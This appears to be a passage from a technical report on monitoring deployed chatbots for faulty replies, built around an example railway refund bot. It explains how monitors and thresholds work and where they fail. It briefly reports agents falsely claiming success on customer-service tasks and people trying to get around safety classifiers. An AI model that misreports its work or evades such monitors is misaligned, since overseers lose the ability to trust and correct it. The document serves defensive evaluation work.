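Suppose the monitor asks the refund bot ten times how long a customer has to claim. Seven answers give 30 days, two give 28 and one gives 90. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80 nats.

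| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All 30 days | 0 |
| Seven 30 days, two 28 days, one 90 days | 0.80 |
| Five 30 days, five 90 days | 0.69 |
| Ten different limits | 2.30 |
| All 90 days | 0 |

Repeatedly sampling answers to a question can catch some errors that a surprisal monitor would miss. For example, if an old leaflet raises the probability of "90" to 0.6, ten answers would split roughly six to four, with an entropy of 0.67 nats.

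Low entropy doesn't prove that a particular reply is right. Suppose the bot gives "30" a probability of 0.95, and one customer is told "90". If the monitor asks the question ten more times, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that every answer will be 30 days. The entropy would then be zero, even though the customer has the wrong limit. The monitor would catch the error if it also compared the reply she received with the new answers.

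A monitor's results also depend on how it groups the answers. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that groups them by their embeddings. The embeddings for 30 days and 90 days differ very little, so this version might put both answers in the same group and report no disagreement.

Checking a reply that contains several facts takes more steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

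A company that repeats questions in a live service also has to disconnect the repeat runs from its other systems. If the refund bot responds to "Yes, file the claim" ten times with access to the claims system, it could file ten claims. The repeat runs also need some randomness, because at temperature zero the answers would differ only through rounding errors in the model's calculations.

### How well sampling works

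Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering general knowledge, life sciences and simple arithmetic. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy based on the exact wording scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, got somewhat lower scores for semantic entropy with three newer models, from 0.66 to 0.78 depending on the model and the questions. On one of the models, two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.55, which is close to guessing, and 0.69. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind many current chatbots.

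Li and colleagues tried to make errors easier to detect by training models to vary their answers more. They expected a model to vary only its wording when it knew the answer, but also its meaning when it didn't. For a Qwen model on trivia questions, the training raised AUROC from 0.732 to 0.839, but ordinary extra training raised it to 0.803, so the added variety accounted for only about a third of the gain. The results differed between models. A railway that rents a closed model may also not be able to train it this way.

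### Errors that repeat every time

Sampling checks rely on errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the railway's only reference text is the old leaflet, the bot may answer "90 days" all ten times, and the entropy will be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used for sampling. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers note that the method doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) cites research that found models can also give false answers with high certainty when they demonstrably have the right information.

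Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much such errors affect detection. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. On four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because answers that all mean the same have zero entropy, while some correct answers vary a little, so their higher entropy makes them look more suspicious than the repeated errors.

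It is harder to establish how common such errors are. Li and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors on one set of questions. Including errors where the wording varied but the meaning did not could only raise that share. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Sampling may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models get larger.

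The subject also matters. In experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, most errors on a test of popular misconceptions stayed the same when the researchers changed the prompt, but many more of the errors on the medical questions changed.

Ganesh and colleagues compared four detection scores on three sets of questions. At the 5% significance level, the scores differed between stable and changing answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in 6. They conclude that current methods detect consistency, not correctness. The results support the claim about consistency, but 6 out of 12 is far more than chance would produce, so the scores do contain some information about correctness.

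A repeated error does the railway the most damage, because every customer who asks the question gets the same wrong answer. It is also the easiest kind for a person to find. An employee who asks the bot about the time limit once before launch will see "90 days", but she would probably miss an error that affects one customer in a hundred.

### Correct answers that differ

Sampling can also raise false alarms. Suppose the customer whose ticket went through the washing machine asks how to find her ticket number. The bot might suggest her confirmation email four times, and the railway's app and the ticket office three times each. All three suggestions could be good, but the entropy is 1.09, higher than for the answers split between 30, 28 and 90 days.

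Farquhar and colleagues give a real example in which the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the other way around, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

The refund bot's monitor could reduce such alarms by asking narrower questions. For example, "How many days after travel can I claim?" has one right answer, and a simple program can compare the numbers. This doesn't work for open questions such as "What should I do now?", where sampling reveals little about whether the advice is good.

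### Comparing a reply with its source

A second model can compare a reply with a trusted text instead of with other replies. This is often called a grounding check. The monitor finds the relevant passage, such as the railway's web page about refunds, and asks a language model whether the passage implies each claim in the reply. It doesn't need to check whether the reply implies the passage, because the reply doesn't have to include everything on the page. A claim the page doesn't support, such as "You can claim within 90 days", fails the check even if the bot would give the same answer every time.

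Claims that the page neither supports nor contradicts are harder to handle. A monitor that flags every unsupported claim will also flag the useful advice to look for a confirmation email. Flagging only contradictions avoids this, but might have let through the device limit that Cursor's support bot invented, if no page mentioned devices.

The check also depends on the passage being correct. If the search program finds the old leaflet, the monitor will accept "90 days" as well supported. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia, the models made fewer errors overall. But rewording a question often changed which passage the search program found, and the models' answers were less stable where this happened. If the refund bot and its monitor use the same search program, both may rely on the same wrong passage. The railway could avoid this by giving the monitor a short page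 of refund rules that an employee has approved.

### Judges that read a written policy

The railway may have requirements that aren't facts in a source text, such as that its bot not discourage customers from making valid claims. A policy classifier is a model that receives such a requirement in ordinary language, together with the conversation and the proposed reply, and decides whether the reply complies. Because the policy is part of the input, the railway can change it by editing a document, without retraining the model. To check the lookup rule, the classifier also needs the record of ticket lookups, as any monitor would.

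The judge model in the customer-service test by Yu and colleagues worked from a list of specific obligations. Broader policies leave more room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document about how the company's models should behave. Each model judged the same 5,000 responses to difficult requests.

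Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. That sounds high, but judges who flagged 40% of responses at random would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

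A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The researchers found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the policy, not from carelessness. In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the model gave a simplified educational example. Claude accepted the response because the model had said it couldn't see any bank's real method, but the o3 judge objected that it lacked a warning about financial advice.

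These figures measure agreement, so they don't show which judge was right. The requests were also chosen to be difficult. Judges would probably agree more often about a 30-day limit than about whether a response was objective.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A railway might use the same language model as both bot and judge. Tan and colleagues tested a simple form of this by asking four models whether their own answers were true. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for errors that varied when the question was repeated, and 0.53 to 0.75 for errors that stayed the same. This method detected repeated errors better than semantic entropy did, but still missed many.

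A different model is less likely to make the same error. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The Llama model is five times as large, though, so some of the difference may come from its greater knowledge. Two models exposed to the old leaflet could easily both answer 90 days.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. They gave a question and its answer to a second model and trained a small classifier to predict from that model's activations whether the answer was wrong. The table shows how well the detector distinguished right answers from the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B on science questions.

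| Model that supplied the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B itself | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.874 |

In this test, the checking model's size mattered much more than its family. Llama, the other family, had a slight advantage when the researchers combined the checking model's signal with the original model's. The detector needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and it usually scored lower when the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on another. But the second model needs only the text of the answer, so in principle a railway could use an open model to check a closed one.

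### Disagreement as a sign of a missing rule

When several models follow the same written policy and still respond differently, the policy itself may be unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such cases by forming 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, an employee wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. A model has to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice.

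The researchers also produced versions of each request that leaned towards one of the two values. This gave them more than 410,000 requests, which they sent to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a request was

D = the larger of the two values' standard deviations,

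calculated from the models' scores. For example, if five models score 6, 6, 3, 0 and 0 on one value, the standard deviation is 2.7. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which is possible only if at least two models differ by three points or more. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

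The researchers then used five OpenAI models and the three judges to check whether disagreement indicated problems in OpenAI's Model Spec. A response failed if a majority of the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests from each group | All five responses passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
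| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. If five models respond in very different ways and all of them fail, there may be no response that satisfies the whole document. The researchers found such requests where one principle required models to assume good intentions and another required them to avoid possible harm.

Disagreement can also reveal missing detail in the document when every response passes. In one case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. The judges passed every response because the document didn't distinguish between a bare refusal and a helpful one.

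But agreement doesn't prove that a policy is clear. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers considered a conflict with the document's rules on presenting different opinions. The results also depend heavily on how one combines the judges' verdicts. By majority vote, all five responses failed for 9.7% of the requests with the highest disagreement. The figure rose to 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

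The railway could use the same idea to look for gaps in its refund rules. It might give several models the rule "within 30 days of travel" and ask for the last day to claim a refund on a monthly season ticket. If some count from the first journey and others from the last, an employee should decide which is right and add it to the rule. The disagreement is useful even if the models have no information about what the railway intended.

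### The cost in extra model calls

The checks differ greatly in how much extra work they require for each reply.

| Check | Extra work for one reply |
|---|---|
| Repeat the question with a different name | 1 new answer |
| Semantic entropy | 10 new answers and 18 to 90 short comparisons |
| Sample answers from the bot and a second model | 10 to 20 new answers |
| Compare the reply with a source | 1 search and at least 1 model call |
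| One judge with a written policy | 1 model call |
| Three judges | 3 model calls |
| Classifier on a second model's activations | 1 pass through the second model, with no new text |

To group answers for semantic entropy, the monitor compares each new answer with the first answer in every existing group, in both directions. Ten answers take nine comparisons, or 18 calls, if they all mean the same, and 45 comparisons, or up to 90 calls, if they all differ. A small model can handle these calls. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* mentions semantic entropy probes, a later method designed to provide a similar signal with less computation.

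Tan and colleagues consider generating 10 to 20 extra answers impractical for a service that has to respond immediately. A company can generate them at the same time to shorten the wait, but it still has to pay for them. If the refund bot sends 10,000 replies a day, checking every one with semantic entropy would require 100,000 extra answers, at 10 per reply. The railway could check only the replies that state a time limit or promise money. If those make up 5% of the total, it would need 5,000 extra answers.

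The railway needs to search for gaps in its policy only when it changes its rules or its model, so the search doesn't make each reply more expensive. Asking five models 300 questions from past customers would produce 1,500 answers, and an employee would have to read the ones that disagree.

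## How often will a monitor be wrong, and where should its alarm be set?

A monitor can miss a faulty reply or flag a good one. Three rates describe how well it works:

- The detection rate is the share of faulty replies that the monitor flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are faulty.

Precision depends on the bot as well as the monitor, because there are few real faults to find when the bot rarely makes mistakes.

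### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of faulty replies and 2% of sound ones. The railway uses it on 100,000 replies from a generative refund bot, 0.5% of which are faulty, and on 100,000 from a well-tested rule-based bot, 0.05% of which are faulty.

| | Generative bot | Rule-based bot |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 500 | 50 |
| Faulty replies flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Good replies flagged | 1,990 | 1,999 |
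| Total alarms | 2,440 | 2,044 |
| Precision | 18% | 2% |

The rule-based bot makes a tenth as many mistakes as the neural one but sets off only 16% fewer alarms, so a manager who only counts alarms would hardly notice the difference.

The general formula is

real alarms / false alarms = (faulty replies / good replies) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

Even a monitor that caught every fault would have a precision of only 2.4% on the rule-based bot. The railway would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% to bring precision back to 18%. The monitor may also catch fewer than 90% of this bot's faults, since many are approved sentences sent to the wrong customer.

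*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that records a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from attacks. If a detector finds 70% of those 20 entries, it needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for just over half of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, even if they had time to investigate each one.

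Language models have the same difficulty with rare faults. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, calculates that if 2% of citations were faulty, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. By the formula above, GPT-5.1's detection rate was about twice its false-alarm rate, compared with 45 times for the railway's monitor.

A monitor's published precision holds only at the fault rate in the test. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for customer-service runs on τ²-bench in which the model claimed a success it hadn't achieved. A simple classifier that flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs found 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were right. This means about 7% of the runs were false successes. If only 0.5% had been false successes, the same classifier at the same threshold would have had a precision of about 6%.

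### Setting the threshold from good replies

Many monitors calculate a score, such as surprisal or semantic entropy, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more good replies. The railway may have too few known faults to choose a threshold from them, but it has plenty of good replies.

A method called split conformal calibration uses only the good ones. The railway first fixes the monitor, then collects n good replies that it didn't use to build the monitor. It sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at position

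k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

where α is the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. With 999 replies and a target of 2%, k is 0.98 × 1,000 = 980. The monitor then flags any reply that scores higher than the 980th smallest score.

This works because a new good reply is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. Only the top 20 places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Tied scores can only lower it. The calculation holds for any distribution of scores, even if the scores are poor at identifying faults. A monitor that scored replies at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 2%, but it would detect only 2% of faulty replies.

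A very low target needs more replies. With 999 replies, the lowest possible target is 0.1%, which puts the threshold at the highest score in the sample. An employee also has to check that the replies are good. An unchecked sample from the generative bot would contain about five faulty replies. If these had high scores, they would raise the threshold, and the monitor would miss more faults.

The 2% is an average over all the samples the railway might have drawn. With any one sample of 999, the actual false-alarm rate would usually be between about 1.2% and 3%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of threshold with a stricter one, which keeps the rate below the target for, say, 95% of possible samples but catches fewer faults.

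### A test on emails

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tried conformal calibration on language models that scored emails for signs of phishing or spam. They calibrated each model on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target of 1% false alarms, and compared the result with the usual method of tuning a threshold on a mixed set of good and bad emails.

| Model | False alarms, usual method | False alarms, conformal | Detection, usual method | Detection, conformal |
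|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

GPT-4o lost so many detections because it gave only ten different scores, such as 0.9 and 0.95. The threshold couldn't separate the many emails that shared a score, so the only safe setting was far stricter than the target. Running GPT-4o three times per email with some randomness and averaging the scores produced 105 different values, and the detection rate rose to 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms. A railway that asks a language model to rate its bot's replies from 0 to 10 would also get too few different scores to set the threshold precisely.

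Schirmer and colleagues applied calibrated thresholds to language models' own output. On mathematics problems, they compared two scores for the same Mistral model, one from a separate model trained to check each step and the other from Mistral's own token probabilities. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, the checker detected more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities detected about half. Calibration limited false alarms in both cases, but it couldn't improve the scores themselves.

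### When new replies differ from old ones

Conformal calibration assumes that a new good reply and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. A model update can break this assumption. If the new model writes longer or more formal replies, they may all score higher than the old ones. After any change to the scoring model, Bista and colleagues recommend freezing it, collecting new good examples, scoring them, recalculating the threshold, and only then putting the model into service. The railway should do the same when its supplier updates the bot.

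New topics have a similar effect. Anthropic built monitors that block help with chemical and other weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26.05% in a harder one. If customers started asking harder questions, false alarms would increase without any change to the monitor.

Bista and colleagues give a limit on the false-alarm rate after such changes. If no event's probability differs by more than ε between the old good replies and the new ones, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε. On the day of the rail strike, when 30% of customers ask about something almost nobody asked about before, ε is about 0.3, so the limit rises from 2% to about 32%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the calibration no longer guarantees that.

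Replies within one conversation aren't exchangeable with replies from other conversations either. A customer who writes unusually may cause high scores in every turn. A threshold that limits false alarms per reply doesn't guarantee the same limit per conversation. If a good conversation has ten replies, each with a 2% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one can range from 2%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 20%, if they never do.

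The railway can avoid both problems by treating each whole conversation as one example. It takes the highest score from each of 999 good conversations and sets the threshold at the 980th smallest of those 999 scores. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does the same for robots, using the highest score from each successful run. The 999 conversations must still be similar to future ones. If customers' conversations get longer, each one gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

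### Estimating the faults that nobody sees

An employee who reads the alarms will find out how many are false. Someone also has to read a random sample of the replies that the monitor didn't flag to find out how many faults it misses.

If a share p of the unflagged replies is faulty, the chance that n random ones include no faulty reply is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If an employee reads 3,000 random unflagged replies and finds no fault, the railway can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% are faulty. That assumes she notices every fault. If she notices only 80% of them, the limit rises to 0.125%.

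Even a limit of 0.1% on the share of unflagged replies that are faulty can leave the detection rate very uncertain. The monitor left about 98,000 of each bot's replies unflagged, so it could have missed up to about 98 faults per bot. Its detection rate could then be as low as 82% for the generative bot, where it caught 450 faults, and 31% for the rule-based bot, where it caught 45. To show that the monitor missed no more than five of the rule-based bot's faults, the employee would have to read about 60,000 unflagged replies and find no faults.

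Planting known faults is an easier way to test a monitor for a very reliable bot. The railway could copy 100 past conversations, plant a fault in each, such as changing "30 days" to "90 days" or removing the lookup, and run the monitor on the copies. If the monitor catches 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 83% to 94%. But that estimate applies only to the kinds of fault in the test, and testers are likely to plant faults they already know how to look for.

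Live use alone may not be enough to evaluate a monitor. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a language-model program that ran for twelve days without raising an alarm, and nobody found a fault it should have caught in that time. The trial therefore showed that the monitor didn't flood staff with false alarms, but it didn't measure the monitor's precision. The evidence that it could catch faults came from past incidents and deliberate sabotage.

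Records made by people can also hide missed cases. *Urgent Journal Messages*, from the British government's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a monitor that searches about 2 million messages a month from benefit claimants for signs of a risk of harm. In 2024, it had a detection rate of 79.7% and a precision of 15.3%, which the department considers normal for such a rare event. But the staff who labelled the data had flagged only messages with certain keywords. An urgent message without those words may count as non-urgent, so missing it would not lower the measured detection rate, and catching it would count as a false alarm.

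Reading missed cases also helps with repairs. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system that checks the quality of online content, sorts the system's misses by cause, such as a badly set threshold, a model that misread the content, or an unclear policy. Each cause needs a different repair.

### Combining monitors

The railway could run two monitors and raise an alarm if either flags a reply, or only if both do. The table shows the results for the generative bot if each monitor catches 90% of faults and flags 2% of good replies. In the first two rows, the monitors' errors are independent. In the last two, half of each monitor's misses and half of its false alarms occur on the same replies as the other's.

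| Alarm raised when | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags, independent errors | 99% | 3.96% | 11% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 81% | 0.04% | 91% |
| Either flags, overlapping errors | 95% | 3% | 14% |
| Both flag, overlapping errors | 85% | 1% | 30% |

Requiring both monitors to flag a reply looks excellent if their errors are independent, but produces 25 times as many false alarms if the errors overlap. The railway therefore has to run both monitors on the same replies and count how often they are wrong together, rather than multiply their published error rates.

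Monitors often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same information or have similar training. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that language-model judges tended to rate runs as more complete when the model confidently claimed success, whether or not it had succeeded. Adding a second judge with the same bias therefore catches few extra errors. With 10% of runs flagged, the best judge found only 13% of the false successes, far fewer than a simple classifier based on word patterns.

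Companies often run a cheap monitor on everything and a better one only on what the first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. The first model cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The first stage made up about 77% of the total cost, but the combination was still much cheaper than running the second model on everything. An alarm is triggered only if both models flag a reply, so the second model can't catch a fault that the first one misses. The researchers therefore set the first model to flag almost all of their known attacks and used the second to clear the false alarms.

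### What to do after an alarm

The railway can block a flagged reply, have the bot try again, hand the customer to a person, or just log the alarm. The best choice depends on what each mistake costs. If acting on an alarm always prevents the harm, it is worth doing when

precision > cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + cost of a fault).

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) assumes two costs for a system that drafts customer-service replies: $50 for an error that reaches a customer and $0.42 for an employee's review of a correct draft. At those costs, reviewing alarms is worthwhile if more than about 0.8% of them are real. It would save money even for the rule-based bot, where the alarms would prevent $2,250 of damage and reviewing the 1,999 correct replies among them would cost $840. This assumes that the employee still reads carefully after dozens of false alarms in a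 row.

Blocking is harder to justify. If each wrongly blocked reply led to a phone call that cost $5, precision would have to be above 9%. The railway should then block flagged replies from the generative bot, where precision is 18%, but not from the rule-based bot, where it is 2%. It could use the same monitor on both bots and respond differently to each bot's alarms.

The response can also depend on the score. For each new email, Bista and colleagues calculate the share of legitimate emails that score at least as high, counting the new email as one of them. If the share is above 10%, the email passes. An analyst reviews it if the share is between 10% and 1%, inclusive, and a specialist reviews it if the share is below 1% but above 0.5%. At 0.5% or below, the system blocks the email, but staff can reverse the block. If the emails are exchangeable, the system will block at most 0.5% of legitimate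 ones.

Having the bot try again after a flagged reply avoids an apology but lets more faults through than blocking does. Suppose the bot gets a difficult question wrong half the time, and the monitor has its usual error rates. If the monitor blocks flagged replies, 5% of customers get a wrong answer, 49% get a right one, and 46% get an apology. If the bot keeps trying until a reply passes, 91% get a right answer and 9% a wrong one. Retrying is no help when the bot always gives the wrong limit because of the old leaflet. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing the error each time, allowing three attempts raises the risk that the customer receives the wrong limit from 10% to 27%. The railway should therefore limit the number of attempts and then send the customer to staff.

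Sometimes the bot can ask the customer instead. In trials, the British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, failed to answer some questions because of how people had phrased them. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the developers added clarifying questions, and that the bot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The developers were still working on letting it hand users over to a person. A later post, Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), states that a partial answer, or none, is better than misleading information.

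A reviewer can stop a faulty reply only if the customer can wait. If the generative bot sends 10,000 replies a day, the monitor raises 244 alarms, which take about four hours to review at a minute each. The delay may be acceptable for claims the bot is about to file, but a customer in a live chat may leave while waiting. Logging the alarms causes no delay, but it is enough only for harmless oddities and mistakes staff can correct in time.

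### Replies that appear while the bot is writing

Many chatbots stream their replies, so customers see the start of a reply before the bot has finished writing it. A monitor that checks only complete replies is too late to stop customers from seeing that part. GOV.UK Chat shows an answer only after a second model call has checked it, and users waited 10.7 seconds on average. Streaming did well in user tests, but the developers said it would require them to redesign some of the safety checks.

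A monitor can check a reply as the bot writes it. Cunningham and colleagues describe monitors that evaluate the tokens in batches, together with the conversation so far. In the mathematics tests by Schirmer and colleagues, monitors with a single calibrated threshold typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Stopping a reply at that point saves some computing, but a customer would already have read the first half.

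A single number can make the refund bot's reply wrong, so the bot could hold back each sentence until the monitor has checked it. If the bot writes 50 tokens a second, a 25-token sentence would arrive half a second late, plus the time for the check. Holding back a full 300-token reply would delay it by six seconds, plus the check. But even when checking one sentence at a time, the monitor would still need the earlier text to check a sentence such as "That one qualifies too."

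A two-stage monitor can keep most of these delays short. DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses one for messages between its couriers and customers. According to InfoQ (2026), the first model takes less than 300 milliseconds and clears most messages, while those it flags can take up to three seconds.

### Error rates from deployed chatbots

Companies rarely publish both error rates for a live chatbot. The lowest false-alarm figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which says that in one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's new monitors refused 0.05% of harmless queries (50 in 100,000), compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues describes the 0.05% as the share of traffic flagged in a shadow deployment, in which monitors run on real conversations without affecting them. Both descriptions can be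 correct if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless and the refusals were hypothetical.

Anthropic gives no detection rate for live traffic. In its tests, people made 198,000 attempts to get around the monitors and found one serious weakness. These monitors check only for help with dangerous weapons, so the results don't show how well a monitor could detect a wrong refund limit.

In two trials of GOV.UK Chat, users made 508 attempts to trick it into giving an inappropriate answer, and the developers report that none succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate of similar attempts would be at most about 0.6%. But people who try to trick a chatbot learn from failure, so later attempts may differ, and the count could leave out a successful attempt that nobody noticed. The chatbot's official record, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, says the team measured precision and recall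 (the detection rate) for some components, but doesn't give the results. An earlier design document, *Output guardrails*, warned that false alarms would restrict what the chatbot could do and said the team would need to assess them in live use.

DoorDash also uses a language model to check the replies of its support chatbot for couriers (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024). ZenML's summary of their article reports that the new system reduced hallucinations by 90% and compliance problems by 99%. Other changes to the chatbot may have contributed to these reductions, so they aren't detection rates. The summary gives no false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how many good replies the monitor stopped.

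*HalluDetect* (2025) checked a legal chatbot's replies for false statements. Its detector found 81% of them when it used a Llama model and 94% when it used GPT-4o mini, and about 55% of its flags were right in both cases. Two older detectors found at least 97%, but only about 30% of their flags were right. They often flagged harmless suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six language models on real users' conversations and concluded that none was reliable enough without further training or examples. Newer models may do better.

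The railway can measure its own rates before it lets the monitor block replies. If it runs the monitor silently on 10,000 replies a day for two weeks, it should get about 3,400 alarms from the generative bot. An employee could read a random 400 of them, and if 18% are real, she would know the precision to within about four percentage points.
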